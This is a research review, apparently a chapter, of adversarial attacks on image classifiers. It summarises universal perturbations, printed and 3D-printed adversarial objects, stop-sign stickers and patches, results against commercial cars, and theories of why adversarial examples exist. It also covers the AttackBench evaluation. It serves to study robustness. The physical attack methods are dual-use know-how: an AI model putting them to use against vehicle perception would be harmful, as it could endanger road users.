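One reply is that gradient attacks are mainly useful for measuring robustness. The company that owns a detector has its weights and can use them to look for errors before anyone else does, whether or not criminals would use the same method. But this works only if the attack is limited to changes a real attacker could make. If a detector fails only on traffic that nobody can send, the test exaggerates its weakness.

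Attackers also don't need the target's gradients. They can compute gradients on a substitute model, as Papernot and colleagues did against commercial image classifiers, or use an attack that needs none. Of the 61 attacks in Dyrmishi and colleagues' review, 32 were black-box and 23 white-box, so researchers in this field already often assume limited access. A study of observed phishing pages also doesn't rule out more sophisticated attacks elsewhere, since a program that evades detection may never appear in a sample.

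These replies justify testing with gradients, but they don't show that criminals have much reason to use them. A2PM took a fraction of a second and computed no gradients, yet it fooled Silva and colleagues' detector far more often than HopSkipJump's valid examples did. Grosse and colleagues didn't report the effect of simply adding manifest features common in harmless apps, so their experiment can't show how much the saliency map helped. Digregorio and colleagues did compare their gradient attack with random insertions. The gradient attack was far better when the limit was 20% more calls, but random insertions succeeded 70% of the time when the limit was 70%. Gradients are most useful to an attacker who has to keep the changes small, and malware authors may not care how many useless calls their program makes.

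## Perturbations that work on many images and in the physical world

Most of the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every input and pass the result directly to the model. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign can't do either, because the same sticker has to work in every frame a passing camera records, at changing distances and angles, and the attacker doesn't control the rest of the picture.

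### One pattern for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern that changes a network's predictions for most photographs. They build it up gradually:

1. Start with an empty pattern and a set of training photographs.
2. Add the pattern to the next photograph. If the prediction changes, move on.
3. If it doesn't, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes the photograph across a class boundary, and add this change to the pattern.
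4. Clip the pattern to the distance limit.
5. Go through the photographs again until the pattern changes enough of the predictions.

Each addition can weaken the pattern's effect on earlier photographs, so the method may need several passes.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made patterns from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel by at most 10 of the 255 brightness steps, and tested them on 50,000 others, first on the same network and then on five different ones:

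| Pattern made for | Labels changed, same network | Labels changed, other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |

The patterns transferred best between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. The reported rates count every changed label, including on photographs the network had already misclassified, so they slightly overstate the loss of accuracy. Still, a pattern made from 500 photographs, fewer than one per ImageNet class, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's predictions.

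The new predictions mostly fell into a few classes, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues think occupy large regions of the input space. Training VGG-F further on images with such patterns helped only a little, and a newly computed pattern still changed 76.2% of its predictions. Computing patterns this way is slow. According to *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024), later researchers trained networks to generate universal patterns instead.

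### Photographs of printed images

A universal pattern still requires control over every pixel. In the paper that introduced the basic iterative method, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether ordinary adversarial examples survive printing. They printed altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under normal indoor lighting, and cropped the pictures automatically. They held the phone roughly straight above the page and used 102 random pictures for each test. With ε = 16 brightness steps, the accuracy of Inception v3 was:

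| Attack | Altered images, digital | Altered images, photographed | Unaltered images, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The attack that was strongest on digital images was the weakest once the images were printed and photographed, while FGSM remained almost as effective. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which these steps destroy more easily. Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the adversarial examples, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of those made by iterative attacks.

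However, FGSM perturbations don't always survive printing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a similar test with six images, in which printing destroyed the perturbations from both FGSM and PGD. Both attacks worked on prints when they computed the loss from a photograph of the print and ignored the printing step during backpropagation, as BPDA does with a defence that has no useful derivative. Accuracy then often fell to zero, with changes of at most 16 brightness steps.

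### Expectation over transformation and the printed turtle

A solid object is harder to attack than a print because a camera can see it from any side. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging method that later defeated randomised defences. Here the attacker averages over different views of the object and solves

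maximise over x′: the average over t of [ log P(c | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ],

where x is the original, x′ the altered version and c the target class. Each t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of lighting. The distance d measures how different the two versions look after the transformation, and λ controls the penalty for that difference.

Suppose a network classifies images of an object from the front, the side and above. One colouring gives the target class probabilities of 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01 in these views, and another gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Optimising for the front view alone favours the first colouring. EOT maximises the average log probability across the views, which is −3.07 for the first colouring and −0.71 for the second, so it favours the second. The logarithm heavily penalises any view in which the target class has a very low probability.

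For a 3D object, x is its texture (the colours on its surface), and t turns the texture into a picture of the object in a random position. Each pixel of this picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the attacker can compute the picture's derivatives with respect to the texture. To prepare for printing, Athalye and colleagues also varied the lighting, added camera noise and simulated the printer's colour errors. The simulation covered every rotation of the object but only a narrow range of camera distances.

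They then 3D-printed a turtle with "rifle" as its target class and a baseball with "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each while moving around it. Inception v3 classified them as follows:

| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network had recognised unaltered prints of both objects in every photograph. Many of the other errors were close to the target class, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. In simulations of 200 combinations of object and target class, the network chose the target class in 83.4% of views on average, so the turtle was not an exceptional case. But the attack used the weights of the network it was tested on, and the method does not guarantee success outside the chosen range of transformations. A wider range also generally requires a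 more visible perturbation.

### Stickers and patches

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered real stop signs with stickers. They averaged the loss over simulated changes and photographs of signs taken in different conditions, and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. To decide where to put the stickers, they first ran the attack on the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the changes in the most vulnerable areas. Like a saliency map, this step finds where changes have the most effect, but it selects regions through optimisation instead of ranking pixels by their derivatives.

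They tested two networks of their own, one trained on American signs and the other on German signs with American stop signs added. The stationary tests covered 15 positions, from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the driving tests, a phone filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour on a straight road, and the network classified every tenth frame. The attack counted as successful only if the network saw a particular speed-limit sign:

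| Change to the stop sign | Network | Stationary | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | not tested |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Eykholt and colleagues cropped each sign by hand before classification. With less careful, partly random cropping, the black and white stickers produced the target class 70% of the time on the American network and 60% on the German one. A car also needs a detector to find signs in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection, but Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their attack fooled the detector YOLO. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) instead proposed putting a sticker of small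 dots on the camera, so that the attacker doesn't have to touch the objects in view.

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues combined EOT with universal perturbations. They optimised a small picture to produce a target class on average over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations. Like JSMA, the attack changes only part of an image and doesn't limit how much those pixels change, but the patch is a single block and works wherever it is placed. VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. With a printed patch beside the banana, it predicted "toaster" with 99% confidence.

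The patch fooled networks far more often than an ordinary toaster picture of the same size did. Brown and colleagues suggest that a classifier that must give a whole scene one label learns to find the most conspicuous object, and that the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. They expected an object detector to label only the patch as a toaster and recognise everything else normally.

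The success rates in "Adversarial Patch" come from patches inserted digitally into 400 photographs at each size, while the banana is a single physical demonstration. On an independent phone app, the printed patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. The turtle and the stop signs are therefore stronger evidence than the patch that attacks work in the physical world, but only against networks whose weights the attackers had.

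### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four recent car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at a security conference in February 2025. They used three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and designed the stickers using two open detectors because they didn't have the cars' own recognition models.

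Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, succeeded in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transferring these attacks between models.

Part of the explanation may be that three of the cars stored the signs they detected. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove past the spot. These three cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If an attack works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign at all ten only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. Creating a false sign is easier, because a single detection is enough. With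 a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, the attacker succeeds about 65% of the time.

Memory can't explain all the failed attacks. The car that didn't remember signs resisted every attack, while the one that was fooled by two of them did remember stop signs. Differences between the cars' models and the substitutes probably mattered too. The tests took place on a rooftop car park at 5 mph, which gave each car more than 20 seconds to detect the sign, several times as long as at normal speed. Wang and colleagues also had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had published the code. Their results show that success against a laboratory network is a poor predictor of success against a product, but with these limits they don't prove that commercial cars are safe.

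### Stripes, light and fake obstacles

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes an attack on cars that uses neither road signs nor gradients. It targets stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing pictures from two nearby lenses. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle behind it then judged part of the vehicle ahead to be closer than it was, which was enough to trigger braking.

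*DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeated patterns cause trouble. For each point in the left picture, the system looks for the best match in the right one. The sideways shift between the two points, called the disparity, gives the distance:

distance = focal length × gap between the lenses / disparity.

If the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the lenses are 0.12 metres apart, a disparity of 12 pixels means a distance of 10 metres. But if the pattern repeats every 4 pixels, disparities of 8 and 16 pixels match almost equally well and give distances of 15 and 7.5 metres. Repetition alone doesn't always cause a large error. In one of the paper's tests, a small patch with a simple repeated pattern produced an estimate of 7.1 metres at a true distance of 7.

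The University of Florida team found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and says that ordinary fences can trigger it too. It ran tests in simulations and with a real vehicle at a controlled site. The university's announcement gives no success rates or commercial car models, so it doesn't establish a risk for particular cars on the road. The team also developed defences that recognise repeated patterns or change how AI models respond to them.

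Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, survey other attacks on vehicle vision. In one, researchers used a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80 km/h. Other attacks use flickering lights that leave stripes in the camera's picture but are invisible to people, or reflective patches that affect the camera only when headlights shine on them at night. Posters on the road can make a detector see obstacles that don't exist, and 3D-printed shapes can look like vehicles to a system that measures distance with lasers.

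The evidence for these attacks varies widely. One team tested a camouflage pattern for cars on a one-tenth scale model and in a simulator, while others tried their attacks outdoors. Gupta and Passerone conclude that camera and laser systems both remain vulnerable. Their examples support this conclusion for the models tested, but given the results on commercial traffic-sign recognition, each attack would need its own test on a complete car.

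### Whether small perturbations match real attackers

Most of these physical attacks make large, visible changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that real attackers usually have no reason to keep their changes small. Most research on defences assumes that an attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small distance. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would have to make changes too small to notice, and found none. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture heavily to avoid a copyright filter, because the viewers won't mind. Malware authors are similarly free to make large changes.

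Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is the stop sign. Anyone who wants a car to miss the sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Signs also fall over in storms, so a self-driving car must cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues make an exception for some earlier work on spam filters, which limited the number of changed features, as JSMA does, and gave a realistic reason for the limit.

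Gilmer and colleagues also point out that a defence can make a simpler attack easier. In their "test set attack", the attacker submits unaltered images and waits for a mistake. PGD training more than doubled the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network on such images, and so more than doubled this attack's success rate. Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network by changing only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing random lines across the images fooled it after a median of six attempts.

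Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of this argument. He noted that attackers care about how easily they can find and repeat an error, as well as how common errors are. FGSM reaches only a tiny part of the input space, but on most undefended models it finds an error there with very high probability.

He also co-wrote the main reply, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). The paper accepts that small-norm limits don't match real threats well and that a model which passes such a test may still fail against other attacks. But it argues that a model which fails the test will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, who usually have more freedom. The limits also make results precise enough to check. The paper adds that adversarial tests can reveal rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random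 tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure.

The reply by Carlini and colleagues is convincing when the attacker can control the model's input precisely, as with an uploaded image. It is weaker for a car, where the attacker may make larger changes but can't set individual pixels, doesn't know the weights, and has to fool the system for several seconds. A small-norm test can therefore reveal a weakness in the car's model without showing that anyone could exploit it from the roadside.

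## The experiment with mislabelled training images, and why adversarial examples exist

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the near-linearity of deep networks, and others later pointed to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or to a shortage of training data. Most of these accounts treat the perturbation as meaningless noise that happens to exploit a weakness. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that it contains real information about the class the network wrongly predicts. In their view, networks learn faint patterns that people can't see but that help to classify ordinary images, and an attacker only has to alter those patterns.

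### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by training a network on nothing but adversarial examples with wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and use PGD to change the image until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the altered image with the target class, and discard the original.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images alone.
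5. Test the new network on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

The L2 limit was 0.5, which averages about two of the 255 brightness steps per input, so the altered images look like the originals. In one version of the experiment the target was random. In the other it was always the next class in the dataset's list, so every bird had the label "cat" and every cat the label "deer". Ilyas and colleagues repeated both versions on a restricted ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs and birds. The new networks had these accuracies on ordinary test images:

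| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The last row is the most surprising, because everything a person could learn from those training images is wrong. A network that had learned from them what cats look like would call an ordinary cat a deer. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the correct class 43.7% of the time and the next class 16.2% of the time, so it had relied mostly on the perturbations.

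As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. The new network then gave the correct class for only 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%. Perturbations made with an adversarially trained network evidently contain little that helps classify ordinary images.

### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, the feature's usefulness is the average of y · f(x). Its robust usefulness is

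the average of [ the minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ].

A useful, non-robust feature has clearly positive usefulness but negative robust usefulness. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

For a linear feature f(x) = w · x with an L2 limit of ε, the worst perturbation lowers y · f(x) by ε · |w|. If ε is 0.5, a feature with a usefulness of 0.9 and a |w| of 0.2 keeps a robust usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. One with a usefulness of 0.4 and a |w| of 3 falls to 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.1. All features have the same variance, so a large |w| means images differ very little in that direction. Ordinary training rewards both features because it doesn't account for how far an attacker could move them.

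### The "robust" dataset

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the training images. They adversarially trained a network and used it to build a replacement for each image x. They started from another training image, chosen at random, and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the robust network's last hidden layer. They then gave the altered image x's label. Any feature that the robust network does not use should keep its value from the random image and so be uncorrelated with the label.

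They then trained ordinary networks on the rebuilt images:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

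Training on images rebuilt with a robust network produced considerable robustness without any adversarial training of the new network. Stronger attacks with up to 2,500 PGD steps lowered its accuracy by at most two percentage points, so gradient masking probably doesn't explain the robustness. The result shows that a network's vulnerability after ordinary training depends at least partly on the data. The data may not explain everything, since the new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of this gap exists because ordinary test images differ from the rebuilt training images.

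### Why adversarial examples transfer

If the fragile patterns belong to the data, networks trained separately on similar data should learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses a pattern for one network would then reverse it for the others. Goodfellow and colleagues had also attributed this transfer to similarities between networks, but they thought the networks all resembled the same linear classifier.

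Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation on five architectures. They trained a network of each architecture on mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50, then measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of each architecture. The architectures that learned most from the mislabelled images were also the easiest to fool with transferred examples. Five architectures is a small sample, and those that resemble a ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for some other reason, but the explanation did predict the pattern.

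### The discussion in Distill

The online journal Distill published several replies in August 2019, together with answers from the original team. One reply concerned the random-target version of the experiment, in which PGD might slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, such as its typical colours, and the new network could learn from those. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images after training on the random-target images, but only 6.81% after training on the next-class images. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which seems to be the restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so the leak may be more important than the comparison suggests. The next-class version avoids this problem because its visible features point to the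 wrong answer.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out that the definition of such features also covers one that combines a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless part. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted the point but replied that such features couldn't produce their results, because the perturbation would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained on the next-class images would learn nothing that helped it on ordinary images.

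Eric Wallace suggested that the new network simply acquires the first network's knowledge through its labels, as in distillation, and showed that networks can also learn from other kinds of wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis. A mediocre classifier might label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green with frogs. A second network trained on that label also learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs. If the first network had relied on patterns that were useless for new images, the second could not have learned anything useful from its labels.

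The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that don't contain useful features. The attack minimises

L(f, x, target class) + the average over i of L(fᵢ, x, correct class),

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are ten others trained for the same task. It looks for a perturbation that fools f but none of the other ten, so it avoids any pattern that the networks share. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with these images:

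| Attack | Success on f | Transfer to a new network | Correct class after training on the images | Next class after training on the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled f almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new network, and a network trained on them learned only to match the visible patterns to the wrong labels. Even with ordinary L-infinity PGD, the new network predicted the next class more often than the correct one, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. Whether a network relies more on hidden or visible patterns therefore depends on the details of the attack.

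Nakkiran also made a dataset with no fragile direction. Its images are entirely black or entirely white, with a little noise in each pixel, and a tenth of them are mislabelled. A simple linear rule could be robust to changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones. But a perturbation of 0.01 changed this network's prediction on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

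Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had claimed that a network would still be vulnerable if every defect in it were fixed, because the fragile patterns would still be useful. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, as they would expect from their explanation of transfer.

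These experiments used L2 and L-infinity attacks, so they don't show whether the few large changes JSMA makes contain useful features or are closer to Nakkiran's bugs.

### Linearity and too little data

FGSM is the best evidence for the linearity hypothesis, since one straight step makes most undefended networks misclassify images. Ilyas and colleagues agree that linearity plays a part but think it is not enough, because some adversarial examples lie where the network is clearly nonlinear, and less linear classifiers, such as those with thermometer encoding, have not proved more robust. Linearity also doesn't explain why a new network can learn to recognise cats from perturbations alone.

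Another explanation is that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues gave a theoretical example in which one training image is enough for an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows with the square root of the number of input values per image. That square root is about 55 for images the size of those in CIFAR-10. The large gains from training on millions of synthetic images support this explanation, although Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that the gains will level off. Nakkiran's example of black and white squares shows how a finite, noisy training set can cause vulnerability by itself.

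Tanay and Griffin proposed that overfitting causes adversarial examples. The experiment with mislabelled images is evidence that overfitting isn't the whole explanation, because patterns that a network had merely memorised from its training set wouldn't help a new network classify test images.

### High-dimensional geometry

Some theorists argue that adversarial examples are unavoidable when inputs have many dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2018 for any classifier that assigns less than half of the input space to a class. An image of that class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

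1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density that the class's images reach anywhere in the space. If the images were spread evenly, U would be 1 and the probability at ε = 1 would be at least 99.3%. On a CIFAR-10 image, that distance averages less than five brightness steps per input.

Real images are not spread evenly. If U is more than about 145, the formula gives a negative number at ε = 1 and guarantees nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the assumption by shrinking the same photographs to several resolutions. As resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the input space, so U would grow exponentially and the proof wouldn't apply. Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolutions on every kind of network tested, as the theory predicts,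 and the added difficulty of aiming at a chosen class shrank. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the design of the networks.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the geometry of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise, used gradients to change it until a network was at least 90% confident that it belonged to a given class, and repeated this many times. They then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A set that extends in nearly every dimension lies close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image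 into it.

Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy accepted lower-dimensional sets, but even the most robust networks' sets had about 250 dimensions. This fits the hypothesis, but the measurements are not independent of vulnerability. Each sample starts from different noise, so if a tiny change makes the network confident, the samples remain almost as varied as the noise. The high dimension may therefore partly reflect how easily small changes fool the network. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a network can't be robust unless this dimension falls, so one highly robust network with a very high dimension would still refute the hypothesis.

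### Superposition

The newest account comes from research on the inner workings of networks. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features through superposition, which gives each feature a direction in the space of activations and lets the directions overlap. This works well as long as few features are active at once, but the overlap makes features interfere with one another.

Suppose a network has to pick the largest of four inputs but has only two hidden units. It could represent the inputs as the directions right, up, left and down, so that the third input lowers the first class's score and the fourth lowers the second's. With inputs of 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the first class scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and the second 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the network correctly chooses the first. An attacker lowers the first and fourth inputs by 0.03 and raises the second and third by 0.03. The scores become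 0.57 − 0.13 = 0.44 and 0.53 − 0.07 = 0.46, and the network chooses the second class although the first input is still the largest. A network with four hidden units could keep the inputs separate and would still choose the first class.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes models vulnerable to attack, using toy models that compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active. Under an attack from earlier work on superposition, vulnerability had a correlation of about 0.99 with the number of features per dimension. Under a standard gradient attack, vulnerability also rose overall but dropped noticeably when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Because these models don't classify anything, the attacks worsen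 their reconstructions rather than cause misclassifications.

Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed, so they could test only the reverse, whether making a network robust reduces superposition. They compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with adversarially trained ones, using sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few features. The autoencoders reconstructed the robust networks' activations more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition.

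Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, with a toy task that resembles the example above and so let them check whether an attack had changed the true answer. When the hidden layer had room for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In compressed networks, PGD's perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps.

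The toy task also offers another explanation of transfer. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were independent and each network arranged its features differently, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. Training on the same task is therefore not always enough for networks to share adversarial examples, and they may also need to arrange their features similarly.

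Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. For each attack on CIFAR-10, they used overlaps in the output layer to predict the effect on the eight classes not directly involved, then compared the prediction with the actual effect. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Both correlations cover only successful attacks, so attacks still worked when these overlaps explained little of their effect. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the comparison uses the output layer, not features recovered from inside the network. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not necessary.

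### Which explanations can be true together

Linearity is compatible with most of the other explanations, because it explains how many small changes add up, while non-robust features and superposition explain which changes an attacker should make. A shortage of data also fits with non-robust features, because a network that has to ignore fragile patterns learns less from each image and so needs more images.

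*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines the ideas of non-robust features and superposition in the same kind of toy model, with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. At every level of sparsity tested, adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 faint features, which reduced superposition because the model had fewer features to store. But the strong features were 30 times as large as the faint ones, so an attack could easily overwhelm the faint ones, and the setup may have almost guaranteed this result. The experiment also suggests another reading of the ResNet-18 results. A robust network might be easier to reconstruct because it has dropped fragile features, even if interference never caused its errors.

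The two accounts lead to different predictions about a network with room for every feature. If fragile patterns in the data are the main cause, the network should remain vulnerable because it still uses them, but if interference is the main cause, it should become robust without any change to its training images. Nobody can yet remove superposition from a large image classifier, but researchers can add it by narrowing the layers. They could train networks of different widths on Ilyas and colleagues' rebuilt images, which contain few fragile features, and check that accuracy on ordinary images stays about the same. If robust accuracy fell sharply as the layers narrowed, interference would be a cause in its own right. If it stayed the same, the fragile patterns in ordinary images would be the better explanation.

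## The attack families compared on one benchmark

Papers that introduce an attack usually compare it with older ones, but each uses its own networks, distance limits and amount of computation. Some report the success rate at one distance and others the median perturbation size, and neither can be converted into the other. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions. Most came from six public libraries, and the rest were the attacks' original code.

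### Equal conditions

AttackBench uses nine networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. One of the CIFAR-10 networks has no defence, one has a certified defence, two use forms of adversarial training, and one uses k-Winners-Take-All, which masks gradients by design. The ImageNet networks are an ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks. Every attack is untargeted and runs with its default settings wherever possible.

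An attack may call the network at most 2,000 times per image, with each forward or backward pass counting as one call. This allows 1,000 steps of PGD. A wrapper around the network counts the calls. After the limit is reached, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but gets no more information about the network. The wrapper also records the closest adversarial example found, because some libraries return the last image even if an earlier one was better.

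The benchmark runs each fixed-budget attack at about ten perturbation limits, because these attacks don't search for the closest adversarial example. It doubles the limit after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one success and one failure, then runs a binary search between those two limits. The runs share the 2,000 calls, which leaves PGD about 100 steps per run.

### The optimality score

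As the distance limit grows, an attack fools the network on more images and robust accuracy falls. The better the attack, the smaller the area under this curve. AttackBench compares the area with that of an imaginary best attack, which takes the closest adversarial example that any tested attack found for each image:

score = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, A is the area for the attack and A* the area for the imaginary best attack. Both areas run from zero to ε₀, the distance at which the best attack has fooled the network on every image. An attack that always matches the best result scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%.

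Suppose that a network classifies four images correctly and two attacks find errors at these distances:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Here ρ is 1 and ε₀ is 4. The area under each curve equals the average distance, with anything above 4 counted as 4. The areas are 2.5 for attack A, 2.75 for attack B and 2.25 for the best results. Attack A scores (4 − 2.5) / (4 − 2.25) = 86% and attack B 71%. A scores higher because it usually finds closer errors. A test at a fixed limit of 4 would rank B higher, because B succeeds on all four images and A on only three.

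An attack's overall score is its average over the networks for one dataset.

### The leading attacks

These attacks had the three highest scores for each distance:

| Distance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Sigma-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3%, VFGA 80.2% | Sigma-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5%, VFGA 71.2% |
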